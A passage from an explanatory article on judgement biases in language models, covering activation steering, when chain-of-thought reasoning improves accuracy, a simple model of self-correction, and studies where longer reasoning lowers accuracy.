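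The scoring may also explain why the warning seemed to make judgement worse. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's answer to the control question. In the published examples, only the altered prompt includes the warning. If the warning makes a model more cautious in general, fewer answers will match, even if the irrelevant detail influences the model less. Results also varied widely within this group, with accuracy rising from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing but falling from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to be especially impatient about immediate rewards.

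Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They compared activity under prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with activity under prompts that warned against it. The average difference gave a direction v, which they subtracted from the activity h:

h′ = h − αv

Steering reduced the bias score by 26–32% in Llama and Qwen. Llama lost almost none of its ability on 25 other benchmarks, but steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its average score on them by 19 points.

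However, the learned directions reduced bias only 1.6% more than random directions did. Directions learned from one type of bias also worked about as well on the others. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's activity rather than from removing something specific to a bias.

### Why it helps to have an answer to check

Written-out reasoning helps most with problems whose answers follow from calculation or logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined published results with tests of 14 models and found large gains in mathematics and logic but much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Avena and colleagues' disguised probability puzzles fit this pattern, because the models did worst on them when they did not write out their reasoning.

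One reason is that a long calculation needs somewhere to store intermediate results. Another is that reasoning models often go back over their work. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models.

Whether this helps depends on how well a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose its first answer is right with probability a, and that a second look fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability g. The chance of ending up right is

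a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f

Suppose 60% of a model's first answers are right. In the bat-and-ball problem, the model can check its answer by adding the two prices to see whether they come to $1.10. This check might fix half of the wrong answers and spoil only 2% of the right ones, which would raise accuracy to about 79%. If the model has no good check and instead switches 20% of its right answers to wrong ones and 20% of its wrong answers to right ones, accuracy falls to 56%.

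In the budget question, allocating 60% might be sensible, so the model has no wrong answer to find. The bias is the difference between that answer and the one it would have given without the question about 87%, but the model gets only one version of the question. More reasoning may only produce better arguments for the number it was already going to choose. A model could deliberately set the 87% aside, but Kraishan's results suggest that these models rarely did so effectively.

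Training probably widens the gap, because a program can reward a model for reasoning that reaches the correct sum but can't reward it in the same way for choosing a good budget.

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate when a question is ambiguous. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on questions about what other people know and believe, models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the failures and that the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, so the researchers built new tasks to find out when accuracy falls.

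Models don't always check the numbers in a question. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that three Claude models and a Qwen model treated sources with specious figures much like plausible ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

These results don't show what much longer reasoning would do. The models Kraishan tested averaged at most about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any question, and all are older than the strongest models of late 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of his experiment on those newer models.
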